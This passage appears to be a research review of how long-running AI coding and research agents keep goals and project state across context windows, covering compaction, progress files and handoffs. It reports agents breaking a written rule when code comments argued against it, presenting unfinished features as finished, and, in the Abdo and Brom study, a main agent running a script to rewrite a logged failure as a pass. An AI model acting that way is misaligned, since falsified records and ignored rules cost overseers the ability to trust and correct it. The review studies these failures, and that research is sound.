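Coding agents can also abandon a written rule when comments in the code give reasons to break it. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, put a rule in AGENTS.md, which their harness loaded into the system prompt, and gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row. One rule told the agent to skip a security check to save time. When comments in the code gave reasons to include the check, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the rule to breaking it in every run by the ninth task. It rarely broke the opposite rule, which required the check. The agent seems to have weighed the rule against other considerations, including claims of legal authority in the comments, and a better memory would not have changed that.

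### Is re-reading the goal enough?

One can argue that the goal and an accurate account of the project are enough, because a model's output depends only on its weights and context. It has no separate motivation that could fade over a week. If the harness supplies the same goal and an accurate account each time, directing the thousandth step toward the goal is no harder than directing the first. The theory also supports this, because an agent with a fixed goal and a correct belief state needs nothing more from its past.

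In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence. They measured how far the word choices of three small or older models strayed from those of GPT-4.1, which had been given the original goal. The gap levelled off over the conversation, and repeating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns narrowed it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reminders lowered the estimated level where the gap settled from 20.4 to 17.6. The improvement was modest, the conversation was short, and differing from GPT-4.1 isn't always a mistake.

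The counterargument is that the goal is never the only thing in the prompt. The goal stays the same length while the history grows, and the history can contain dozens of examples of doing something else. In Menon and colleagues' study, many successors followed the bad examples even though their prompts contained the right goal. On a real project, the competing influence may be part of the agent's own plan. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team in which the agent responsible for checking answers pursued its part of the goal at the expense of the whole, rejecting answers until a run that could have succeeded failed.

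This is a good reason not to rely on text alone for constraints that an agent must never violate. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a system that stores an obstacle's position outside the conversation and uses software to check the planned route before a robot arm moves. That works when a program can recognize a violation. A broad goal is harder to check because a sensible change of plan can look like drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) found no general criterion for telling whether an agent has maintained its goal.

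The evidence suggests that recent models can preserve a clearly worded goal by re-reading it, at least over the few dozen steps that these experiments cover. Agents failed in the fund experiment mostly because their history was full of behaviour that conflicted with the goal, and in the item search mostly because they had no record of their progress. Resetting the context and supplying the original goal again would remove the conflicting behaviour, but it would also lose any progress and learned constraints that were not kept in the agent's notes or surroundings.

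## Compaction: continuing from a summary

The model that compacts an agent's history, usually the same one that does the work, has to choose what to keep before it is clear what the rest of the task will require.

### How a history becomes a summary

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe the procedure in a notation that fits many current harnesses. Just before an agent's t-th compaction, its context has four parts:

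- P, the fixed prompt, which contains the standing instructions and the task
- Mₜ₋₁, the previous summary, which is empty the first time
- Hₜ, the history since the previous compaction
- Rₜ, the most recent action and its result

The compactor, C, writes a new summary:

Mₜ = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Rₜ)

The harness then rebuilds the context as P, followed by Mₜ and Rₜ. It keeps the fixed prompt and the latest interaction word for word, and removes the old summary and the history.

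Compaction starts when the free space in the window falls below a threshold. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave one model a window of about 80,000 tokens and set the threshold at 10,240, so compaction began when the history reached roughly 70,000 tokens. The remaining space leaves room to write the summary. They instructed the model to record the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps. Their harness normally keeps the last two turns instead of one, so the agent still sees exactly what its latest commands returned.

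The model writes the second summary from the first one and the newer history, not from the original messages. A detail missing from the first summary can return only if the agent comes across it again. If each compaction had a 90% chance of preserving the billing project's rule about invoice numbers, the rule would have a 59% chance of surviving five compactions.

Compaction also takes time, because in most harnesses the agent waits while the model writes the summary. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that this waiting made up 26 to 44% of total running time in tests on coding and web research.

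### Why larger windows don't remove the need

Any fixed window fills up if the work goes on long enough. A long history is also expensive, because the harness resends it at every step. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step has a million-token prompt after 1,000 steps, and the model has received about 500 million tokens in total. If the agent instead compacts its history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 80,000, its average prompt is 45,000 tokens and the total is about 45 million. Providers can reuse some of their processing of repeated text, which narrows the difference in cost. Compaction also saves less if the agent has to redo work. Min and Chen found that their version of compaction used 12 to 46% fewer tokens than keeping the full history in three of four settings, but 7% more in the fourth, where the agent needed more steps.

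Length alone may also reduce a model's accuracy. The Slipstream paper by Chen and colleagues cites 2025 experiments by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell by 13.9 to 85% as the input grew, even though the input still contained everything the model needed. That wide range gives little idea of what to expect from any particular model, and the experiments predate current models. The Slipstream paper also cites Anthropic's advice to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

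Direct comparisons mostly favour keeping the full history while it fits in the context window. The table below gives success rates for models without special training in compaction. It includes results from *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026), which compared a 128,000-token window with a 32,000-token window that the agent could compact up to three times. The tests cover simulated apps (AppWorld), office documents and email (OfficeBench), web research (BrowseComp-Plus), bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0).

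| Agent and test | No compaction | Compaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 84.1% | 76.8% | Min and Chen |
| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 85.3% | 74.8% | Min and Chen |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OfficeBench | 82.1% | 78.9% | Min and Chen |
| MiniMax-M3, OfficeBench | 82.1% | 84.2% | Min and Chen |
| Qwen3.5-4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 49.2% | 40.7% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SWE-bench Verified | 49.8% | 45.8% | Jiang and colleagues |
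| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 59.5% | 59.8% | Li and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20.6% | 21.3% | Li and colleagues |

Compaction beat keeping the full history by more than a point only once. But the largest window in these comparisons held 160,000 tokens, and the AppWorld histories peaked at only about 12,500 to 14,000 tokens on average, so their length was unlikely to hurt performance much. The results show how much performance an agent loses by summarizing a history it could have kept in full. They don't show whether a model does better with a good summary than with a full million-token window. For now, the best reasons to compact are that long histories don't fit in the window and cost too much.

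### Two hundred interrupted tasks

The most detailed test of compaction is *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from November. It started with three kinds of task: questions that take many web searches to answer, bugs in open-source software, and workspace tasks that use files and tools, drawn from an internal set. A fixed agent, the executor, tried each task three times. The researchers kept 200 tasks that it solved every time: 79 in search, 96 in coding and 25 in the workspace set. They also dropped runs with fewer than eight rounds of interaction. The executor was Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding, and GPT-5.5 Codex for the workspace tasks.

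They then took one successful run of each task and cut it off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Twelve models each wrote a summary of everything before the cut, with a target of 10% of the original length. A calibration program had each model revise its summary until the length was close enough or the model had made 30 attempts.

The executor continued from each summary three times. It still had the original task in its prompt, and its files were as they had been at the cut. It could take only as many actions as the successful run had taken after the cut. If that run took 40 actions and the cut came after the 20th, the executor had 20 left.

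It finished the task 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% of the time with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve writers.

| Model writing the summary | Search | Coding | Workspace | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 75.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6% | 79.2% | 32.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9% | 76.0% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
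| Average of all twelve | 43.2% | 74.2% | 32.0% | 56.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (lowest) | 31.6% | 67.7% | 8.0% | 46.0% |

The executor, files and action limits were the same for every writer, so the 22.5-point gap between the best and the worst, whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, is good evidence that summary quality matters. The order near the top is less certain, and with only 25 workspace tasks, the scores in that column could easily change.

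GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the summaries with the original histories, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments. A typical history contained 28 pieces of information that the executor needed. The summaries preserved 69% of them, left out 25% and distorted almost 6%. The executor repeated finished work in 55% of the failed continuations where this was possible, and did so 18 percentage points more often when the summary lacked an important fact. However, Chen and colleagues report these patterns only for failures, so it is unclear how often the executor succeeded despite the same errors.

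An agent can also find an answer faster from a summary than from its full history. In one search task, the executor had gone through 145 rounds and about 700,000 characters without finding a candidate answer. A link to the right article had appeared in round 22, but the executor had not opened it. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary listed the link as a lead to check, and in one continuation the executor confirmed the answer in three actions, compared with another 49 in the original run. With most of the other summaries, which didn't mention the article, the executor usually found it again faster than the original run had.

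### Why search gets worse and coding gets better

The executor's search success fell with later cuts, from 52.9% at the first to 34.6% at the last, while its coding success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. To find out why, Chen and colleagues ran the executor with no history and no summary. In coding, these runs started from either the original repository or the repository as it was at the cut.

| What the executor had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
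|---|---|---|---|
| **Search:** task only | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| **Search:** task and summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| **Coding:** task and original repository | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| **Coding:** task and saved repository | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| **Coding:** task, saved repository and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

Reading a web page changes nothing on the web, so without a summary the executor has to start its search again. After a late cut, it has only a quarter of the original actions left to do so. The summary adds 26 to 27 points at every cut, so later summaries aren't less useful. But after a later cut the executor is less likely to make up for a poor one, because it has more to redo and fewer actions left. The action limit probably isn't the whole explanation, because among search tasks with the same cut, those with more actions left didn't do significantly better.

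In coding, the earlier work is still in the files. At the last cut, the executor succeeded 71.9% of the time with the saved repository and no history, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original code. By then, the earlier run had usually edited the code, and 41% of the successful continuations took at most two actions. This fits the belief-state account, in which an agent needs memory only for what it can't currently observe.

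The summary still added about 14 points at the second and third cuts, presumably because the code doesn't show which fixes the agent had rejected or what it planned to check next. At the first cut, the summary made no clear difference, because the 2.7-point difference is less than one task out of 33.

### How much of the loss comes from compaction?

The experiment doesn't show that compaction caused the whole drop from 100% to 56.7%, because it didn't include a continuation with the full history and the same action limit. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the failures because the executor had previously solved every task three times out of three. But in those attempts it didn't have to match the pace of one particular successful run.

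The number of actions needed clearly varies between attempts. When limited to three quarters as many actions as the original attempt, the executor solved 48.5% of the first group of coding tasks from scratch. If so many fresh attempts are that much shorter, others are probably longer than the original, and those would fail under the limit even with a perfect memory. More than 90% of failures in each kind of task came from running out of actions. Successful continuations typically used 86% of their allowance on coding tasks and 93% on workspace tasks, so many were close to running out too.

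The 10% limit on length is strict too. The average coding history at the first cut was 2,300 tokens, which leaves about 230 tokens for the summary, or less than a page. The executor also had none of the recent messages that harnesses usually keep word for word. On the other hand, each task involved only one compaction, and a project that lasts weeks would go through many. The benchmark is therefore better at ranking summary writers than at predicting how often a working agent will fail after compaction.

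AppWorld gives a rougher but fairer estimate, because its comparison includes full history. Ordinary compaction lowered the two agents' scores by 7 and 10 points, but compaction happens unusually early in this setup.

### Losing facts and losing one's place

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, suspected that summaries both lose facts and cause *execution-state mislocalization*, in which an agent loses track of what it has finished, what remains and whether it should stop. They tested this in AppWorld, where the agent can query the apps' data again at any time. If summaries only lost facts, the agent should need a few extra steps to look them up and then recover.

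In this August study, they took recorded runs and gave the agent, MiniMax-M3, four versions of its context at the same decision point:

- the full history
- the old summary followed by the new history in full
- an updated summary that covered the new history
- the old summary, with the new history left out

The messages after that stretch of history were the same in all four versions. The researchers then sampled 24 next actions for each version, without carrying them out, and compared how often each action came up. Their measure is zero when two versions lead to the same mix of actions and one when they share no actions. If an agent chose to search 70% of the time with one version and 50% with another, and otherwise chose to stop, the measure would be 0.2.

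The difference from the full history was 0.149 when the agent could read the new history in full, 0.233 when it had the updated summary, and 0.289 when the new history was missing. By this measure, the summary preserved only about 40% of the effect of reading the new history in full.

Another test measured whether the agent stopped when the task was complete and stopping was all it had left to do. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, it stopped in 45% of samples when it had a summary, 67% when it had the full history, and 77% when it had only the most recent messages. Those messages lacked most of the early facts, so missing facts alone can't easily explain why the agent did worse with a summary. But Min and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the possible causes. A summary might omit a recent result, misstate the agent's progress, or contain the right information in a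 form that the agent doesn't use well.

With the same 2,000-token limit, agents completed 42% of tasks when they kept only recent messages and 73% when they used summaries. This supports the usual design, in which the harness summarizes older material and keeps the latest turns word for word.

Much of the loss may come from the wording of the instruction. Min and colleagues collected pairs of summaries from 12 compactions, with one summary in each pair leading to few blocked or repeated actions and the other leading to more. A model used these pairs to propose five new instructions, and the researchers chose the one that worked best on a separate set of tasks. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it raised MiniMax-M3's success rate from 71.4% to 77.1%, still short of the 85.7% with full history. The same instruction raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% with full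 history.

### When a summary's plans pass for facts

Compaction instructions usually call for decisions or next steps as well as a record. This was true of 21 of the 29 that Min and Chen collected from widely used agent systems. The model therefore does some planning while it summarizes, and the agent that later reads the summary can't reliably tell the plans from the facts.

In October, Min and Chen examined 667 summaries from AppWorld. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote them using the standard instruction from OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. A separate model judged whether each entry had a source in the results of the agent's actions or in the previous summary. It found no source for 3% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, and for 68% of open to-do items. The judge tends to miss sources, so these figures are upper limits.

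The researchers then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. No result supported 22 of these entries, and results contradicted another three. In one task, a user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do item to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

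The same problem could arise with the undecided question about closed accounts in the billing project. If a summary listed "archive the closed accounts" as the next step, the agent might archive them without knowing that nobody had agreed to it.

Entries without a source were correct 91% of the time, almost as often as the others. Agents presumably follow summary entries in successful runs too, so the 29 failures don't show how risky it is to follow one. The failures also come from only a few scenarios, and language models did the tracing.

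An experiment that removed the unsupported entries provides better evidence. In *source-judged compaction*, a judge checks each new summary and deletes entries without a source before the agent sees them. In every setting, this raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts, by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna's average success rate rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, close to the 84.1% it reached with full history. However, MiniMax-M3's average on OfficeBench fell by a point.

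The method works partly because the original instruction stays in the prompt, so the agent can still read the request after the summary's version of it is gone. In a long conversation, the user's earlier messages would also have to count as sources. Otherwise, the judge might delete the invoice rule, which came from a chat message rather than the result of an action.

Slipstream checks a summary against what the agent does next. The agent keeps working from its full history while another model call writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and intentions behind the agent's latest steps. If any are missing, the judge has the summary corrected. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points and cut running time by up to 39.7% in tests with two smaller models. The method can catch only errors that show up quickly, but in coding, 88% of all errors first affected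 the agent's behaviour within three steps.

Chen and colleagues attribute about 90% of the compaction failures in their tests to omissions, whereas Min and Chen mostly found unsupported additions. The tasks may explain the difference. An AppWorld agent can look up a missing fact, so omissions do less harm, but a web research agent that loses the right candidate may never consider it again.

### Training models to compact

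Developers can also train a model to write better summaries and to work from them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the outputs that led to success more likely. This is difficult for summaries because a summary's effect may become visible only hundreds of steps later.

CompactionRL gives the summary the same reward as the rest of the run, based only on whether the agent solved the task. It multiplies the weight of each earlier part of the run by (γλ)ᴺ, where γλ is slightly below one and N is the number of tokens the model generated in later parts. Without this correction, the method would treat an early summary as though success had followed immediately.

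Training raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 59.8% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the model used compaction both before and after training. The smaller GLM-4.7-Flash gained 5.5 and 6.7 points on the same benchmarks. The developers of GLM-5.2, a much larger model, have since used the method in its training.

Li and colleagues also trained a version to work from summaries without rewarding it for writing them. With GLM-4.5-Air, this version scored 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the gain on that benchmark came from learning to continue after compaction. It scored only 21.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which suggests that writing better summaries mattered more for command-line work.

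On SWE-bench Verified, the trained GLM-4.5-Air did better with compaction than with an uncompacted 160,000-token window, where it scored 61.8%. It also beat a version trained without compaction in the larger window, which scored 64.0%. This is the best evidence here that compaction can beat a larger window, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because an agent that can compact an 80,000-token window three times has up to 320,000 tokens to work with in total.

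RECAP adds a more immediate reward. After a compaction, it compares the model's probabilities for each token it writes in two cases, one with the summary in context and one with the full history. The total difference is

D = Σ KL(π(· | summary, s) ‖ π(· | full history, s))

where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, s is everything since the compaction, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. D is zero if the summary leads to exactly the same behaviour as the full history. Training rewards summaries that keep D low, and also teaches the model to act on a summary as it would have acted on the full history.

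Compared with training on task success alone, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, with a 32,000-token window. Both halves of the method were necessary. Rewarding only the summaries lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score to 56.7%, and training only the later actions hardly improved the SWE-bench Verified score.

A model trained and tested with a 128,000-token window and no compaction still did better, at 63.8% and 55.5%. Jiang and colleagues closed most of the gap in web research and about half of it in bug fixing, though only for one small model. They also treat behaviour under the full history as the standard to match, so D doesn't reward a summary for correcting a mistake that the agent was about to make.

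Compaction can also fail for mundane reasons. *T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a training campaign for a command-line agent in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested length didn't match the available context. The harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents then repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limit.

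This was a configuration fault, so it is not evidence of how well models can summarize. But training still produced runs and rewards as if nothing were wrong. The researchers warn against responding to such growth by penalizing long runs, which would not have fixed the memory loss.

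## Notes and project files that carry work across context windows

An agent can also record its task state in files as it works. The harness can then clear the context window at any time, and a fresh agent can continue from the files.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness built this way and compares long projects to software work done in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Even Claude Opus 4.5, working in a loop with compaction, fell short of a production-quality app when given only a short request, such as one to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website.

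### A feature list and a progress log

In Anthropic's harness, the first agent writes a set-up script, a feature list and a progress log, but doesn't build any features. It also saves a first version of the project in git, a program that keeps a history of changes. Each saved version is called a *commit* and has a short message describing what changed.

The feature list for the claude.ai copy had more than 200 entries. Each described something a user should be able to do, gave steps for checking it, and started out marked as failing. To check the "New Chat" button, for example, an agent had to click it and verify that a new conversation opened with a welcome screen and appeared in the sidebar.

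In *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, each later agent starts with an empty context window and follows the same routine. It reads the progress log and the last 20 commit messages, then picks the most important feature still marked as failing. Before writing any code, it runs the set-up script and a basic test of the whole app, since adding a feature to a broken app would probably make things worse. It then builds that one feature, tests it, marks it as passing, commits the code and updates the log.

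Anthropic designed this routine around three failures. Agents tended to attempt the whole app at once, and often ran out of context halfway through a feature they hadn't documented. The next agent had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the app to work again. Building one feature at a time makes a context window more likely to end just after a commit, when the files contain most of what the next agent needs.

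Later in a project, an agent would sometimes see plenty of working features and declare the job finished. The feature list shows what is still missing, which working code does not, so an agent that finds 140 entries marked as failing can tell that there is more to do.

Agents also marked features as done that didn't work for a user, often after testing only parts of the code. The harness therefore includes instructions to test the app in a real browser, as a user would. The browser tool couldn't reliably detect some pop-up windows, so agents could still miss bugs in features that depended on them.

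One weakness of the feature list is that the agent doing the work also decides when to mark a feature as passing. Anthropic's engineers stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown text file. But AI Engineer (2026), in notes on a talk about the harness, points out that JSON doesn't prevent destructive edits.

In the billing project, the feature list could have one entry for each of the forty tables, and the progress log could record that the single big copy failed. Somebody could turn the rule about invoice numbers, which is not a feature, into a test that compares every invoice number before and after the move. Each later agent would run that test without having to know about Monday's chat message. The question about closed accounts is harder to store this way, because no test can pass or fail until somebody makes a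 decision.

Anthropic's account comes from internal experiments in which the engineers introduced these parts together. It explains why each file should help but can't show how much each contributes.

### Wrapping up as the window fills

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to wrap up early near the limit of its context window, an example of what Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) calls "context anxiety". The result can look the same as declaring a project finished too soon, but the cause is different. An agent may stop early even when it has identified missing features, so a feature list alone may not help.

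The simplest remedy is to tell the agent never to stop a task early, however little context remains, as Anthropic suggested in a 2025 guide to its Claude 4 models. Sonnet 4.5 tended so strongly to stop early that even compaction wasn't enough, because the same agent carries on afterwards and can keep hurrying to finish.

Anthropic's engineers therefore used context resets, and gave each fresh agent a structured note on the previous agent's state and the next steps. This stopped agents from wrapping up early, but it used more tokens, took longer and made the harness more complicated.

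When the engineers ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, they no longer needed the resets, so they went back to one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic described the behaviour as "gone" in one account and "largely removed" in its March 2026 account. It published no rates in either, so the size of the change is unknown.

Opus 4.5 still had the other problems, since Anthropic's November account used it to illustrate why a long project needs more than compaction. Wrapping up early was therefore partly a habit of particular models. A model with a perfect record of its project could have had the same habit, so better notes would not have cured it.

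### Separate planning, building and checking

The March 2026 harness has three agents that communicate through files. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It avoids detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would spread to everything built on it. A builder then writes the app, and an evaluator uses the finished app to look for faults.

In the first version, the builder worked in *sprints*, each covering one feature. Before each sprint, the builder and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. One sprint, for the level editor of a game-making app, had 27 criteria. The evaluator also scored the design and the code, and if any score fell below a fixed threshold, the builder had to try again.

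Anthropic separated the two roles because agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see it is mediocre. In early runs, the separate evaluator still approved work after finding real problems, which it dismissed as minor. An engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments were reasonable.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on the game-making app, using Opus 4.5 for both. According to a table that walkinglabs reproduces in a course on harnesses, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the characters in its game didn't respond to the controls. The three agents took six hours, cost $200, and made a playable game. The comparison covers only one app, and the three agents cost about 22 times as much, so the better result could be due to better organization or just more effort. The comparison is also weak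 evidence about memory, because the single agent stopped after 20 minutes and may never have filled its context window.

After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints. The builder worked coherently for more than two hours on a browser-based music studio, in a four-hour run that cost $124. The engineer kept the planner because without it the builder made apps with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, which found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

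| | November 2025 harness | March 2026, first version | March 2026, simplified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Plan | Feature list from the first agent | Specification from a planner | Specification from a planner |
| Amount of work at a time | One feature | One feature | The whole app |
| When the window fills | Context reset | Compaction | Compaction |
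| Final check | The agent that built the feature | A separate evaluator, after each sprint | A separate evaluator, after the build |

The newer models needed less help staying organized but still presented unfinished features as finished. VentureBeat describes a simpler form of independent checking that is now in Claude Code. The user states a condition, such as "all tests pass", and a second model checks whether it holds whenever the agent tries to stop. If it doesn't, the agent has to continue.

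### Keeping the whole record

A progress log contains only what an agent thought worth writing down, whereas the session log in Anthropic's hosted service, introduced in April 2026, records everything. A harness can use the session log to restart after a crash or to fetch any part of the history, such as the events just before a particular action. Anthropic built it this way because it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need.

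In the billing project, the head of finance's message would stay in the log even if every summary and note left it out. But to find it, the agent would have to suspect that such a rule existed and search the log.

An experiment suggests that coding agents may not look up saved material even when they can. Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, varied the parts of a simple harness across 176 matched settings, with four models and two sets of coding tasks. Some versions let the model recover material that the harness had removed from its context. The models rarely used this option, and it didn't improve their accuracy. That may be because a coding agent can usually find what it needs in the code. The experiment didn't test whether agents would look up information that the code may not contain, such as a rule from a chat message a week ago.

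Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) applies the same approach to agents whose work has no planned end. Such an agent is inactive until an event, such as an incoming message or a timer, starts a run, and at the end it saves information about what happened. The guide recommends adding each event to a persistent list before starting a run, so that a crash doesn't lose the event and two simultaneous events don't start competing runs. The list also tracks the status of each event, much as a feature list does for features.

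### Eight rounds over fifteen days

Anthropic's examples mostly ran for a few hours. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied the records of longer projects they had done themselves with Claude Code in September and October 2026. The nine pieces of work included revisions of two technical books, a numerical solver, video analysis software and the paper itself.

One workflow stores almost everything in files. The agent writes a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user has to approve each one before the next stage begins. A status field in each file records that approval. A main agent then gives each task to a fresh helper, which sees only that task and a list of the files it may change. The main agent ticks off finished tasks and keeps a log of what happened, including departures from the plan.

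One book revision took eight rounds over fifteen days, counting each start or resumption as a round. A feature of the video software took nine rounds over six days, and the agents finished all 42 of its tasks. In three of the projects, a session also ran out of context and continued from an automatic summary. Each time, the agents resumed work from the ticked tasks, the log and the status fields, which together recorded which stage the user had approved, which tasks were done and what had gone differently from the plan.

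The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks across the nine pieces of work. Nearly all the unfinished tasks were for the two books, where the agents completed 63 of 354, compared with 225 of 227 for the other seven pieces. The record lists one book's revision as interrupted and the other's as still in progress, so the unfinished tasks don't mean that the agents lost track of the books.

The one clear failure to resume properly was in the second book revision. Its log still listed a round as "in execution" although nothing was running. Under the workflow, the next session should close such a round together with the user. A later session asked where the work had stopped, but left the round open.

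A status that an agent writes in a file can become outdated if its session ends unexpectedly. For example, an agent that marks a job as running can't correct the entry after its session ends, so a successor that reads the file can't tell whether another agent is still working on the job. Software that detects the end of a session could update the entry instead.

Accurate notes also don't guarantee that anyone will act on them. During four tasks on the first book, helpers noted that the text of a chapter never referred to two of its figures. The main agent copied the note into the log every time, but nothing happened until the authors noticed the problem while reading the chapter.

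The main agent could also change its own records. In the same project, it logged that an undeclared change had stopped the round, and seconds later ran a script to rewrite that entry as a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived, but the agent carried on in the same round. Abdo and Brom suggest leaving such checks to software that the model can't override, though they didn't test this.

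The study had no comparison group, and Abdo and Brom designed, used and evaluated the workflow themselves. Claude Code also did much of the analysis, on logs it had written. The records show that agents can resume from files repeatedly over two weeks, but not whether the same agents would have done nearly as well with the project's own files and an ordinary summary.

### Does continuity belong to the model or the harness?

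Suppose an older model completes 40% of a set of long projects without context resets and 60% with them, while a newer model completes 70% either way. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Anthropic described for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Resets add 20 percentage points for the older model and nothing for the newer one, so they reduce the newer model's lead from 30 points to 10. There is no single correct way to divide the credit between model and harness, because the value of each depends on the other.

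The project's state has to be stored outside the model's weights, but developers can train the model to decide what to write down, when to reread it and whether the work is finished. This explains why Anthropic could remove resets and sprints as its models improved but still kept files and session logs. Wang found a similar shift with planning, which made weaker models more accurate but mostly saved money with stronger ones.

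The overall effect of harnesses is less certain. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test in which one model scored between 68% and 88% on the same 25 tasks, depending on which of eight harnesses it used. Composio, a company that sells tools for agents, published the test.

That gap is only the difference between 17 and 22 tasks. If all eight harnesses had given the model the same 78% chance on every task, and it had tried each task once, luck alone would typically have produced a gap of about 20 points between the best and the worst. Luck would matter less if the model could reliably solve some of the tasks with any harness. Even so, the test is weak evidence that the best harness was better than the worst.

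In Wang's larger experiment, managing the context mattered more when the window was small, and most of the benefit came from keeping the agent from running out of space in the window. This suggests the harness may make little difference on a task that fits comfortably in one window but a large difference on one that doesn't, so comparing harnesses on short tasks could miss most of their effect on a week-long project.

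### Standard harnesses and each developer's best

The main reason to test every model in the same harness is to make their scores comparable. If one model has a planner, an evaluator and $200 to spend, and another works alone for $9, nobody can tell from their scores which model is better at long projects. A fixed harness also helps track progress over time. When a developer releases a new model and a new harness together, a higher score could come from either.

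But the same harness isn't equally fair to every model. Context resets would have helped Sonnet 4.5 and only slowed Opus 4.5 down, but a harness without them would have made Sonnet 4.5 look worse at sustained work than it was when properly set up. Developers know about these differences and design around them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers sixteen current Claude models and begins with advice for individual ones. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes some of the company's earlier advice as outdated, including strict rules once built into Claude Code.

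A model that fails in a generic harness might have failed because it had no usable place for its notes. Each developer's best harness is therefore the better choice for finding out whether an agent can do a project at all, and it is closer to what customers use. But a developer can keep improving the harness until it suits the test, and the score may then be a poor guide to how the agent would do on other projects.

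The two kinds of test measure different things, so evaluators who can afford both should run both and publish the cost of each. When testing continuity, they should also report what the harness keeps when a context window ends and who checks that the work is finished. Without those details, readers can't tell from the score whether an agent stopped early out of habit, lost its notes or wrongly concluded that it had finished.

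## Taking over unfinished work and returning after an interruption

Over fifteen days, the agents in Abdo and Brom's study repeatedly resumed a book revision from files, but nobody tested how well they would have done with less to read. Testing this requires a controlled handoff, in which several successors continue from the same saved files but receive different accounts of what their predecessor did.

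### The files alone, or the files and a record

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, ran this experiment with 75 software bugs rated as taking between 15 minutes and four hours to fix. They use "handoff debt" to mean the work a successor must do to rediscover what its predecessor already knew. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, started on every bug. Each run could be interrupted at three points: after the model's first edit to the source code, after the first test result following an edit, and after the first edit following a failed test. All 75 runs reached the first two points, but only 31 reached the third, which gave 181 handoff points in all.

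At each point, a successor received the original bug report and the half-finished code. It also received one of the following:

- nothing else
- the raw trace, with every command, edit and result up to that point
- a prose summary by the predecessor's model
- structured notes, with fixed fields for things like changed files, the latest test result, remaining doubts and the recommended next action

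Every successor's prompt included an instruction to check the record against the code before relying on it. The successors were Gemma 4, Devstral Small 2 and another copy of Qwen. KC and Budathoki measured the successors' effort in agent events, which include the model's actions and the results its tools return.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 175 events, 34.3% solved |
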